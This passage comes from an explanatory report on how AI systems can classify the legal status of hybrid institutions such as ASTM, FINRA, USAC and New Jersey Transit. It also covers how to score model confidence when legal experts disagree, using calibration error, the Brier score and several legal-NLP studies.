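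The opposing argument is that people must be free to read and copy the law, whoever wrote it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, accepted a version of this argument in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002). It held that a private model code enters the public domain, as law, when a town enacts it. But it distinguished such enactments from laws that merely refer to an outside standard, as most laws that rely on ASTM's work do.

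ASTM and two other organizations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards online. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether standards lose their copyright when a law incorporates them. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider fair use, a defense that allows some copying of protected works. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Public.Resource.Org, holding that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use.

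The next case tested whether a business could do the same. UpCodes, a for-profit company, runs a website of building codes, and ASTM sought an order to stop it from displaying the ten standards. On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld a refusal to grant it. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026), the judges found that three of the four fair-use factors favored UpCodes and that the fourth was equivocal. ASTM publishes standards to tell the industry about current best practice, whereas UpCodes posts only the editions in the law, to show what the law is. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, which takes the rights holders' side, objects that the judges mistook the company's stated mission for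 the actual purpose of its copying.

The objection is partly persuasive, because a builder may read the same page for both purposes. The ruling is also preliminary and decides only that UpCodes will probably win. Both appeals courts avoided holding that ASTM had lost its copyright, so a model that treats a standard as public domain because it is law goes further than either court did. The fair-use argument would be much weaker for a newer edition that no law has adopted.

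### Antitrust: the boiler code and the steel vote

Antitrust law forbids businesses to conspire against competitors. Two cases about standards show how it treats private bodies whose texts governments usually adopt.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted by the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). A small company, Hydrolevel, had begun selling a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He and the chairman helped write a letter asking the subcommittee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman drafted the unfavorable reply. The manufacturer's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

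The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable by 6 votes to 3, although ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that ASME's officials had acted with its apparent authority and that liability would give it a reason to supervise them. The majority called ASME "in reality an extra-governmental agency", a phrase from an earlier case, but did not classify it as public. ASME was liable because it was a private body, since antitrust law largely exempts state governments when they act as governments. Its public influence made the justices more willing to hold it responsible.

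*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt with few changes. The association was about to vote on a proposal to approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires, in the code's 1981 edition. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit.

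Allied Tube relied on a doctrine that protects businesses when they lobby a government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. It argued that the association was in effect a legislature, because so many governments enacted its code automatically. The Court rejected this argument by 7 votes to 2. It reasoned that, whatever influence the association had in practice, "no official authority has been conferred on it by any government", and that some of its voters stood to profit from restricting competition.

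### Private bodies that exercise delegated power

Some private organizations do more than write texts for governments to adopt. Congress or an agency gives them part of the work of running a regulatory scheme, and opponents then argue that a private body has received power that only the government may hold.

The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC) is a private nonprofit that helps run a federal fund for telephone and internet service in places such as rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the payments using USAC's estimates of how much money the fund will need. The full Fifth Circuit found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2024, partly because of USAC's role.

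The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, by 6 votes to 3. The Court held that the FCC had kept all the decision-making power and relied on USAC only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC also appoints USAC's board and approves its budget. USAC therefore remains private, and its estimates have no legal force until the FCC accepts them.

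The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, is more independent. It investigates and fines firms, and can expel them. FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a decision by one of its hearing panels or officers, describes it as a private membership organization and traces its origins to exchanges that traders formed voluntarily in the 1790s. Membership is no longer voluntary in practice. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that Congress requires securities traders to join a registered association, and that FINRA is the only one.

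When FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities, Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether it was private or governmental. Alpine said that Congress had given FINRA too much power with too little supervision if it was private, and that nobody had properly appointed its officers if it was governmental. The D.C. Circuit mostly avoided this dilemma in November 2024. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it, had a chance to review the decision, but it let the proceedings against Alpine continue.

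One judge on that panel, Justin Walker, had earlier written that the government controlled FINRA's work "from start to finish". In 2024 he wrote that FINRA uses its enforcement powers "unilaterally" until the SEC accepts an appeal. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* presents this as ironic. Close government control helps Alpine argue that FINRA is a public body, while weak control helps it argue that the delegation to FINRA is excessive. A model that quotes either of Walker's sentences should explain which argument that sentence supports.

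The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, who had also heard the Institute of Peace case, dismissed seven of Alpine's eight claims. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held FINRA to be a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight. The eighth claim, about the right to a jury, had to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

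A month before Howell's ruling, a federal judge in North Carolina dismissed a broker's challenge to FINRA because the court no longer had jurisdiction (Bloomberg Law, *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir*, 2026). The broker's lawyers announced the dismissal under the headline *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2026). A court without jurisdiction cannot make a binding ruling on whether FINRA is constitutional, so an assistant that relied on the headline would wrongly report that the court had held FINRA unconstitutional.

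Two appeals courts disagree about a similar body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which works under the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) again struck down the Authority's enforcement powers and held that *Consumers' Research* did not change the analysis. Courthouse News reports that the Sixth Circuit had upheld the scheme because it considered the Commission's oversight sufficient. Both courts call the Authority private but disagree about how much supervision its work needs.

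Their disagreement also affects how people describe the Authority. The Fifth Circuit said Congress empowered it to "create and enforce" national rules. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), which responds to states that want the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, says the Authority's role is to "propose rules" and "assist" the Commission. A model that adopts either description favors one side of the dispute.

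### Public effect and public status

The argument for treating such bodies as public is that they can have the same power over people as a government, so they should be subject to the same safeguards. The law requires governments to be open and fair and to answer to voters or courts because people cannot escape their decisions by taking their business elsewhere. A manufacturer cannot escape DVGW's decisions either if its fittings are unsellable without a certificate. If private associations were exempt from these safeguards, a government could avoid them by handing its work to one. The Court of Justice's adviser in *Fra.bo* added that some EU countries use public standards bodies and others private ones, so a rule that covered only the public ones would apply unequally. Berry (2026) argues similarly in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that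 if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

The objection is that influence does not give an organization public authority. A dictionary's definition can decide a court case, but that does not make the publisher a court, because the judge chose to rely on the dictionary and could have ignored it. Similarly, a city council that enacts the electrical code could amend or reject it. If wide influence were enough to make a body public, a standards organization would become governmental just because many governments liked its work. The function tests for state-owned firms avoid this result because they usually also require state control or special legal powers.

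The objection defeats the claim that public effect changes an organization's status, but it does not show that private bodies should escape every rule designed for governments. The court in *Fra.bo* applied one such rule to DVGW without reclassifying it. The distinction between influence and authority also depends on whether the government really decides. A council that has enacted every edition unread for thirty years still has the authority, but the private committee makes the choices. This is hard to challenge in American courts after *Consumers' Research*, which Legis1 reads as accepting an agency's approval however freely the agency gives it. To find out who makes the rules, one can check whether the government has ever changed or refused a draft.

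### Three questions for a classifier

When an AI system describes a private standard as having legal force, it should identify the law that refers to the standard, the edition that has legal force, and the legal effect. For example, "Toy manufacturers must follow the CEN standard" is wrong if following the standard only creates a presumption that a toy is safe, because a manufacturer may prove safety in another way. A standard that no law refers to may still bind parties who agree to it in a contract.

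A classifier should record whether an organization can change someone's legal position without a further government decision. USAC cannot, because its figures need the FCC's approval. If a law adopts a private body's standard "as amended", that body can change people's legal obligations by amending the standard. FINRA is harder to classify because it brings cases and decides them first, and the SEC reviews the result later. The classifier should therefore also record when the review happens and whether a penalty takes effect before it, since the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling depended on that.

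The classification depends on whether the legal rule applies to the organization, its text or its conduct. If someone requests ASTM's internal emails under the Freedom of Information Act, the question is about the organization, and the Act doesn't cover ASTM because it is not a federal agency. If someone wants to post an ASTM standard online, the question is about the text, so the edition and the fair-use rulings matter. If a manufacturer suspects that competitors packed an ASTM committee, the question is about conduct, and *Allied Tube* is the starting point.

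## What disagreement among experts shows

Experts disagree about an institution's status when they apply the same rule to it and reach opposite conclusions. New York's and Pennsylvania's highest courts disagreed in this sense about New Jersey Transit, since both had to decide whether it shared New Jersey's immunity. The tort and tax rulings on the Reserve Banks are not such a disagreement, because they applied different rules.

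*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree, and looks for such questions in appeals court decisions with at least one dissent. Dissents are easy to find, but this method misses the many questions about hybrid institutions that never reach an appeals court.

### Four sources of disagreement

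Experts may disagree because they rely on different facts, apply different tests, weigh the same test's factors differently, or rule at different times, when different law applied. The long dispute over New Jersey Transit includes examples of most of these.

Research can resolve a disagreement about facts if somebody has recorded the missing fact. *Don Karns v. Kathleen Shanahan* (Chagares, 2018) decided a Third Circuit appeal by two preachers whom New Jersey Transit's officers had arrested on a station platform. The opinion relied on a 1989 assessment of the company's finances because neither side had offered newer figures. When New York's highest court later heard Colt's case, Judge Garcia asked the company's lawyer how the judges could know whether the facts behind *Karns* still held, according to a transcript from the New York Courts. A model should look up the company's current statute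 and accounts before it treats two rulings as a disagreement about law.

Research can usually resolve disagreements between sources from different dates too. In 1989 the full Third Circuit held that New Jersey Transit was not an arm of the state, based on three factors: who would pay a judgment, the company's status under state law, and its autonomy. A 1997 Supreme Court decision then led the Third Circuit to stop treating payment as the most important factor. With payment given less weight, a three-judge panel in *Karns* applied the same factors and held that New Jersey Transit was an arm of the state.

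Research can only partly resolve a disagreement about which legal test to use. Singas pointed out in *Jeffrey Colt et al. v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* that a 2019 Supreme Court decision required states to respect each other's immunity but did not explain how to tell which bodies share it. New York and Pennsylvania therefore used different lists of factors. A model can find out which test binds the court that would hear a case. If no higher court has chosen a test, the model should give the result under each.

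Disagreements about how much weight each factor deserves are the hardest to resolve. Judge Roth, who dissented in *Karns*, had the same facts, factors and precedents as the majority. In Cetient's text of *Don Karns v. Kathleen Shanahan*, she called the company's funding a "strong indication" against immunity and the other two factors "weak support" for it. No document could show how many weak reasons outweigh a strong one. A higher court can settle this by ranking the factors, as Sotomayor did in *Galette*. Until then, a model can only explain which factors each side emphasized.

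*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar problem in exam grading. Three examiners and three language models graded an essay from the Thai bar exam. All six noticed the same missing citation, but they put the answer in different bands because the grading rules did not cover this case. One examiner was consistently strict on the contested answers, two were generous, and the models were in between. A clearer grading rule would settle this disagreement, but rereading the essay would not.

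### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, studied whether a model is less confident when judges disagree. They collected about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and recorded how the judges voted on each article of the human rights convention that a state was accused of violating, which gave 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on only about 7 percent of these pairs, often with a single judge dissenting.

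The researchers sorted the sources of disagreement by whether they came from the case or from the judges. Judges may disagree about a case because the law allows several readings, the account of the facts is complex, or the social and political context is contentious. They may also disagree because they make careless errors, hold different values, come from different legal cultures, or change their views as the law develops. The researchers left out disputes about evidence, which they considered outside this court's work.

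The researchers tested some of these explanations by comparing how evenly the judges divided in different groups of cases. Judges divided slightly more evenly when the defendant was a country with a strong democratic reputation, and more evenly when the applicant was vulnerable. They disagreed slightly less in cases the Court had selected as legally important, although the researchers had expected more disagreement. The researchers concluded that social and political context matters more than unclear law in explaining disagreement.

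The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference between countries is small, and the Court chooses its important cases after deciding them, so it may favor ones the judges agreed on. The result for vulnerable applicants is also doubtful. The paper gives a p-value of 0.006, but its t-value of 1.89 implies about 0.06, which is above the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

The researchers then trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations, and evaluated its confidence in two ways. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of predictions and 70 percent of them are right, the gap is 20 points. Distance from the votes compares the model's probability of a violation with the share of judges who found one. If six of seven judges found a violation (86 percent) and the model gave it a probability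 of 99 percent, the distance is 13 points.

| Measure on the test cases | Unanimous (1,463 pairs) | Split (112 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score (F1, higher is better) | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Calibration error | 23.3 | 29.9 |
| Calibration error after temperature scaling | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Distance from the votes | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Distance after temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| Distance after training on vote shares | 24.7 | 40.7 |

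Before any adjustment, the model did worse on split votes than on unanimous ones by every measure. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, greatly reduced the calibration error. It did so by pulling all the model's probabilities toward 50 percent, which brought them closer to the judges' votes in split cases but further from them in unanimous ones. Training on the judges' vote shares barely helped. Split votes were harder for the model on average, but the difficulty of each one had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of –0.07).

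A vote share is also an imperfect target. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the judge from the country being sued dissents more often than the other judges when the Court finds a violation, so a 6–1 vote does not mean that the losing side had a one-in-seven chance.

LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) later argued in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that datasets should keep each person's answer and separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates disagreement that would remain among the experts from a model's lack of information about their views.

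Newer models do seem to express more uncertainty where experts disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from three law-trained annotators and ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, to 14 questions about the legal philosophy in each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. But for most models, the most common difference from an annotator was that the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the annotator gave a definite answer. Some of the models' uncertain answers may therefore reflect a general tendency to avoid definite ones.

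### Disputed labels in French court decisions

French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. For example, a judge who writes that growing rent arrears do not prove bad faith is applying the article that presumes good faith. Lawyers who search for the article's number will miss the decision. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested whether models can find such passages.

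The researchers started with 182,155 decisions from first-instance civil courts. A search model produced 40,566 candidate pairs of a passage and an article, and OpenAI's o3 model classified 4,206 of the passages as applying the article. They chose 1,015 of these for legal experts to check. The sample was difficult by design, because o3, a strong model, had wrongly accepted every incorrect pair in it.

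Two experts labeled all 1,015 pairs and disagreed on 339, about a third. One expert answered "yes" for 67 percent of the pairs and the other for 50 percent. A third expert decided the disputed pairs and answered "no" for 314 of them. In many of those 314, the passage only reported facts or one party's claims.

The best combination of models reached an F1 score of 0.70. Where the final answer was "no", it wrongly answered "yes" for 14.3 percent of the disputed pairs and 8.4 percent of the undisputed ones. Seven of the nine individual models also showed a statistically significant difference in this direction. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of the combination's 66 false positives, about two-thirds. They were only a third of all pairs, but they made up 56 percent of those whose final answer was "no", which are the only pairs where a false positive can occur.

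The paper's title overstates the finding, since disagreement among the experts predicted false positives but not errors in general. The system also missed 172 genuine applications, mostly on pairs where the first two experts had agreed. Counting both types of error, it was wrong on 17 percent of the disputed pairs and 27 percent of the undisputed ones.

Calibration error was 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on undisputed ones. When the system gave a probability of 80 to 90 percent, the final answer was "yes" for 98 percent of undisputed pairs but only 38 percent of disputed ones, though only 24 disputed pairs fell in that range. This is a serious failing if the third expert was right. But the error partly reflects that expert's strict reading. The third expert answered "yes" for only 7 percent of all disputed pairs, so a model that gave each one a 50 percent probability, matching the first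 two experts' split, would also score badly.

### What carries over to hybrid institutions

The European judges decided whether states had violated human rights, and the French experts decided whether passages applied particular articles. Neither study concerns the legal status of institutions, so the error rates do not measure how often a model would misclassify a central bank or a state-owned firm.

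The testing method does carry over. A developer who asks several lawyers to classify state-owned firms should keep each lawyer's answer as well as the final one, and measure a model's accuracy and confidence separately on the firms the lawyers agreed about and those they didn't. A single average could hide the fact that a model is reliable on finance ministries but overconfident on hybrids. Similar checks are useful when models grade other models' answers. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, model and human graders differed most on answers that the human graders disagreed about among themselves.

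In one case from the French study, a court had written that a copy of a credit agreement was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from the Civil Code. One expert thought the court was applying the Code, but the other two disagreed because consumer credit has its own rules of proof. The system wrongly answered, with 87 percent confidence, that the court was applying the Code. A model would make a similar mistake about an institution's status if it read "instrumentality" in a state's transit statute and applied the definition from bribery law.

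### Weighing authorities instead of counting them

When experts disagree, a model can't reliably treat the share of authorities on each side as a probability, as the table shows. It lists seven rulings on whether New Jersey Transit was an arm of New Jersey, followed by the Supreme Court's.

| Ruling | Arm of the state? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, full court, 1989 | No | A fresh judgment under older law |
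| Third Circuit, *Karns*, 2018 | Yes, 2–1 | A new weighing of the same factors |
| Third Circuit, 2019 | Yes | Little, since it relied on *Karns* |
| Federal trial court, after *Karns* | Yes | Almost nothing, since *Karns* bound it |
| Pennsylvania Superior Court | No | A separate judgment, later overturned |
| New York Court of Appeals, 2024 | No | A separate judgment under its own test |
| Pennsylvania Supreme Court, 2025 | Yes | A separate judgment under its own test |
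| U.S. Supreme Court, *Galette*, 2026 | No, 9–0 | A binding answer on immunity in other states' courts |

Four of the first seven rulings favor the company, but two of those four repeat *Karns*. In 2019, the Third Circuit cited its own earlier analysis. In the trial court ruling, which Justia reproduces, a man suing the company objected that *Karns* rested on facts from 1989, but the judge followed it. *Karns* may also have influenced the Pennsylvania case, since an appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) shows that the company had cited it in that case from the start.

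Statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* votes have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* – 1)ρ)

independent votes. When ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. When ρ is 1, as when lower courts must follow the same precedent, a hundred rulings are worth one.

The same problem arises when a developer polls several models. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict which of two versions would do better in an experiment, with 16 votes per panel. The correlation between votes was 0.34 to 0.51, so 16 votes were worth only about two or three independent ones. Polling may work no better on legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models that are now old agreed with one another more often than with the courts on cases that had divided judges. Agreement among models is therefore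 weak evidence that they have classified an institution correctly.

Parties to a dispute are not independent experts. New Jersey Transit had money at stake, and the 23 states that asked the Supreme Court to defer to a state's own label have their own companies and agencies to protect. Counting them as 23 expert opinions would favor whichever side recruited more allies. Their brief may still contain a good argument, which a model should judge on its merits.

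Authorities also differ in rank. Chagares explained that even a decision of the full Third Circuit must give way to a later Supreme Court holding that conflicts with it. Models do not always account for rank. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on European human rights cases and found that they relied too heavily on the findings of national courts, some of which higher courts had overturned. The models were also sometimes vague where the European Court had reached a firm conclusion.

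A higher court's ruling outranks a lower court's only on the questions it decides. *Galette* concerned immunity in another state's courts, whereas *Karns* concerned immunity in federal court. *Karns* is now hard to defend because the Supreme Court drew its test in *Galette* partly from cases about federal courts, but *Galette* did not directly decide the question of immunity in federal court. A model should explain this instead of marking *Karns* as overruled.

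A split among lower courts also doesn't mean that each side has an even chance of winning. The highest courts of New York and Pennsylvania disagreed about New Jersey Transit, yet the U.S. Supreme Court was unanimous. That one result doesn't prove the odds were lopsided beforehand, but a model could have found better evidence than the one-to-one split. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that its precedents had "consistently and predominantly" examined whether a state had made a body legally separate and liable for its own judgments, as New Jersey had done with New Jersey Transit. A model that had read those precedents in 2025 would have had reason to favor New York's answer, but not to be certain of it, because Pennsylvania's highest court had access to the same precedents and reached the opposite answer.

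### Does ranking authorities defer to power?

A critic could object that ranking authorities rewards power instead of expertise. Politicians appoint the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, who need not know more about public transit companies than the judges they overrule. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Court was infallible only because it was final. If models always repeat the highest court's view, they may also make its mistakes harder to notice.

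The objection confuses what the law currently is with whether a court decided well. Someone injured by a New Jersey Transit bus in Manhattan needs to know whether a New York court will hear the case. The Supreme Court's rank matters here because other courts must follow its ruling. Reporting the ruling does not mean endorsing it.

If the user asks whether the Court was right, a model should compare the reasons on each side instead of relying on the Court's rank. It may find a dissent or a law professor's article more persuasive than the binding opinion. Whatever the user asks, it should keep a record of losing arguments, because a later court may adopt them. Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that courts already do this by publishing dissents alongside the binding decision. In 2024 a model would have been right to report that *Humphrey's Executor* protected members of the Federal Trade Commission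 from dismissal without cause, and wise to add that several justices wanted to overrule it.

The objection is stronger when a court depends on the government whose company it is classifying. If judges risk dismissal for ruling against a ministry, their decision still shows how the law works in that country, but it is poor evidence that the company is independent of the state. A foreign court deciding a bribery case would want to know who appoints the managers and where the profits go.

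Rank also cannot settle a disagreement between courts that have no higher court in common. If a French court treats a foreign bank as part of a state and an English court treats it as a separate company, neither court outranks the other, so the bank's creditors need to know which country its assets are in.

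## How to score a model's confidence when experts disagree

A model should be more confident that a finance ministry is public than that New Jersey Transit is an arm of the state. To test this, a developer has to score the model's confidence as well as its answers. The usual scores assume that each question has one right answer. A question about a hybrid institution may not have one, so the developer must first decide what to compare the model's confidence with.

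### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level *p*,

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model departs from this. The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence (80 to 90 percent, for example), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

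ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ – confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 institutions. It is 90 percent confident about 60 of them and gets 45 right (75 percent). It is 60 percent confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right (65 percent). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low ECE does not show that a model can tell institutions apart. Suppose 40 of the 100 institutions are public, and a model gives all 100 a 40 percent chance of being public. It is always 60 percent confident in "not public" and is right 60 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero, even though it gives a ministry and a bakery the same probability. A second model gives each public institution a 90 percent chance of being public and each of the others a 10 percent chance. It classifies every institution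 correctly, but its ECE is 0.10 because it is only 90 percent confident each time.

The Brier score ranks these two models correctly. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ – *y*ᵢ)²

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to "public", and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the institution is public and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always gives 50 percent would score 0.25. The uninformative model scores 0.24 and the accurate one 0.01. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the best human forecasters of public events typically score between 0.15 and 0.20, though these scores depend on how hard the questions are.

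The Brier score also rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a true chance η and a model gives it probability *q*, the model's expected score is

(*q* – η)² + η(1 – η)

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) uses this identity to compare models. The first term is zero only if *q* equals η, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no model can remove.

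### Why the majority label misleads

When experts disagree, developers usually treat the majority's answer as the correct one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can make a perfect model look worse than a mediocre one.

The researchers used about 1,500 pairs of English sentences, drawn from a larger collection, that earlier judges had disagreed about. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers imagined an "oracle", a model that reports the exact share of people who chose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But its confidence is lower than that wherever people disagree, and expected calibration error (ECE) treats the difference as error. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, which it could lower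 only by reporting more agreement than there was. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that was right on 74 percent of the pairs, scored better, with an ECE of 0.14.

Baan and colleagues proposed comparing a model's probabilities with the label distribution, the share of experts who chose each answer. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. For a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of experts who chose it. They also compared the model's uncertainty with the experts' disagreement, and checked whether both ranked the answers in the same order. Temperature scaling looked less effective under the new measures. It cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the label distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

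Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when annotators disagree. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. When they tuned the scaling to majority labels, ECE against those labels fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent. Against labels drawn at random from the annotators, it rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent, because scaling had pushed the model's confidence on the divided items further above 70 percent. With RoBERTa, scaling had instead narrowed the range of the model's probabilities, so its effect on divided items depends on how overconfident the model was before scaling.

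Accuracy against the majority label also doesn't measure how well a system reflects disagreement among annotators. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that grade the severity of online bullying. All five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4.1 percent of comments. Systems with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of the annotators' labels.

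### Three judges against two

Suppose three of five judges say a company is public under some rule. Model A gives "public" a probability of 60 percent and model B gives it 95 percent.

| Measure (lower is better) | Model A: 60% | Model B: 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score averaged over the five votes | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| Distance from the judges' share | 0 | 0.35 |

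If the majority label, "public", counts as the correct answer, A scores (0.60 – 1)² = 0.16 and B scores (0.95 – 1)² = 0.0025, so B does much better. If every vote counts as an outcome, A scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24 and B scores (3 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 5 = 0.3625, so A does better.

The identity for the expected Brier score explains the second row. The judges' disagreement contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to both scores. A's distance from the judges' split adds nothing, and B's adds 0.35² = 0.1225. Although A matched the judges exactly, its score is barely better than the 0.25 of a model that always gives 50 percent. A developer should therefore compare Brier scores only between models that classified the same institutions, since a test with more disputed cases produces worse scores for every model.

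Five votes are also a small sample. If the judges represent a whole profession, the 60 percent has a standard error of about 22 points, so the profession might well be split evenly or four to one. With 100 votes, as in the sentence data, the standard error would be about 5 points.

With few votes, the choice of distance matters too. Baan and colleagues call their distance a proper scoring rule, which is true only if the experts' true shares are known. Suppose 60 percent of all lawyers would say "public" and the developer asks just one of them. A model that reports 60 percent will be off by 48 percentage points on average, while one that reports 100 percent will be off by only 40. Absolute distance therefore gives the exaggerated report a better score. Squared distance does not have this problem, which is a reason to prefer the Brier score when a panel is small.

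Experts sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong. If two of five lawyers misclassify an institution because they misread its share register, a model should give the correct classification a probability close to 100 percent, not 60 percent. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this point about medical and crowdsourced labels, and warns that adjusting a model toward the annotators' level of agreement can make it less calibrated to the truth. The distribution of expert labels is therefore a good target for a model's confidence when experts disagree about how to weigh a legal test, but not when they disagree about facts. Developers can separate the two kinds of dispute by asking the experts for their reasons, showing them one another's evidence and letting them revise their labels. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the law.

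### The experts' split and the court's ruling

Model B's answer may be better than it looks when compared with the five votes. If the five judges are the court that decides the case, three votes make the company public, and B's 95 percent was an excellent forecast of the ruling. Scoring against the majority is therefore correct for a forecast of what a court will do, but it is a mistake for the sentence data, because a majority of annotators has no authority over what a sentence means.

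The question "How likely is it that this company is public?" can mean either what share of experts would call the company public or how probable it is that the deciding court will. A developer should ask the model for each number separately, then score the share against the experts' votes and the probability against the court's ruling.

The chance that one judge votes "public" is related to the chance that a majority does, but the two are rarely equal. If each of five judges independently has a 60 percent chance of voting "public", a majority will do so about 68 percent of the time. If the judges always vote together, the chance stays at 60 percent. Real courts fall somewhere between these two cases, and a forecaster who knows the precedents and the judges can make a more accurate estimate than either figure.

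Forecasts of rulings can be reliable when a model is confident. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle in 102,721 American civil cases, using only documents filed before the outcome. The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time overall, and 95 to 97 percent of the time when they gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent. Better information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but did little for unpredictable ones. These were ordinary disputes, such as injury and contract claims, and cases about a hybrid institution's status are probably more like the unpredictable ones.

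A single ruling is weak evidence of whether a model is well calibrated. If the model gives an outcome a 70 percent probability and the court decides the other way, the model may still be well calibrated. Only a large set of rulings can show whether outcomes it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

No study has measured how well models' confidence matches their accuracy on questions about institutional status, so the evidence comes from other tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88 percent confidence and 79 percent accuracy. They were overconfident on the hardest questions, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and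 underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

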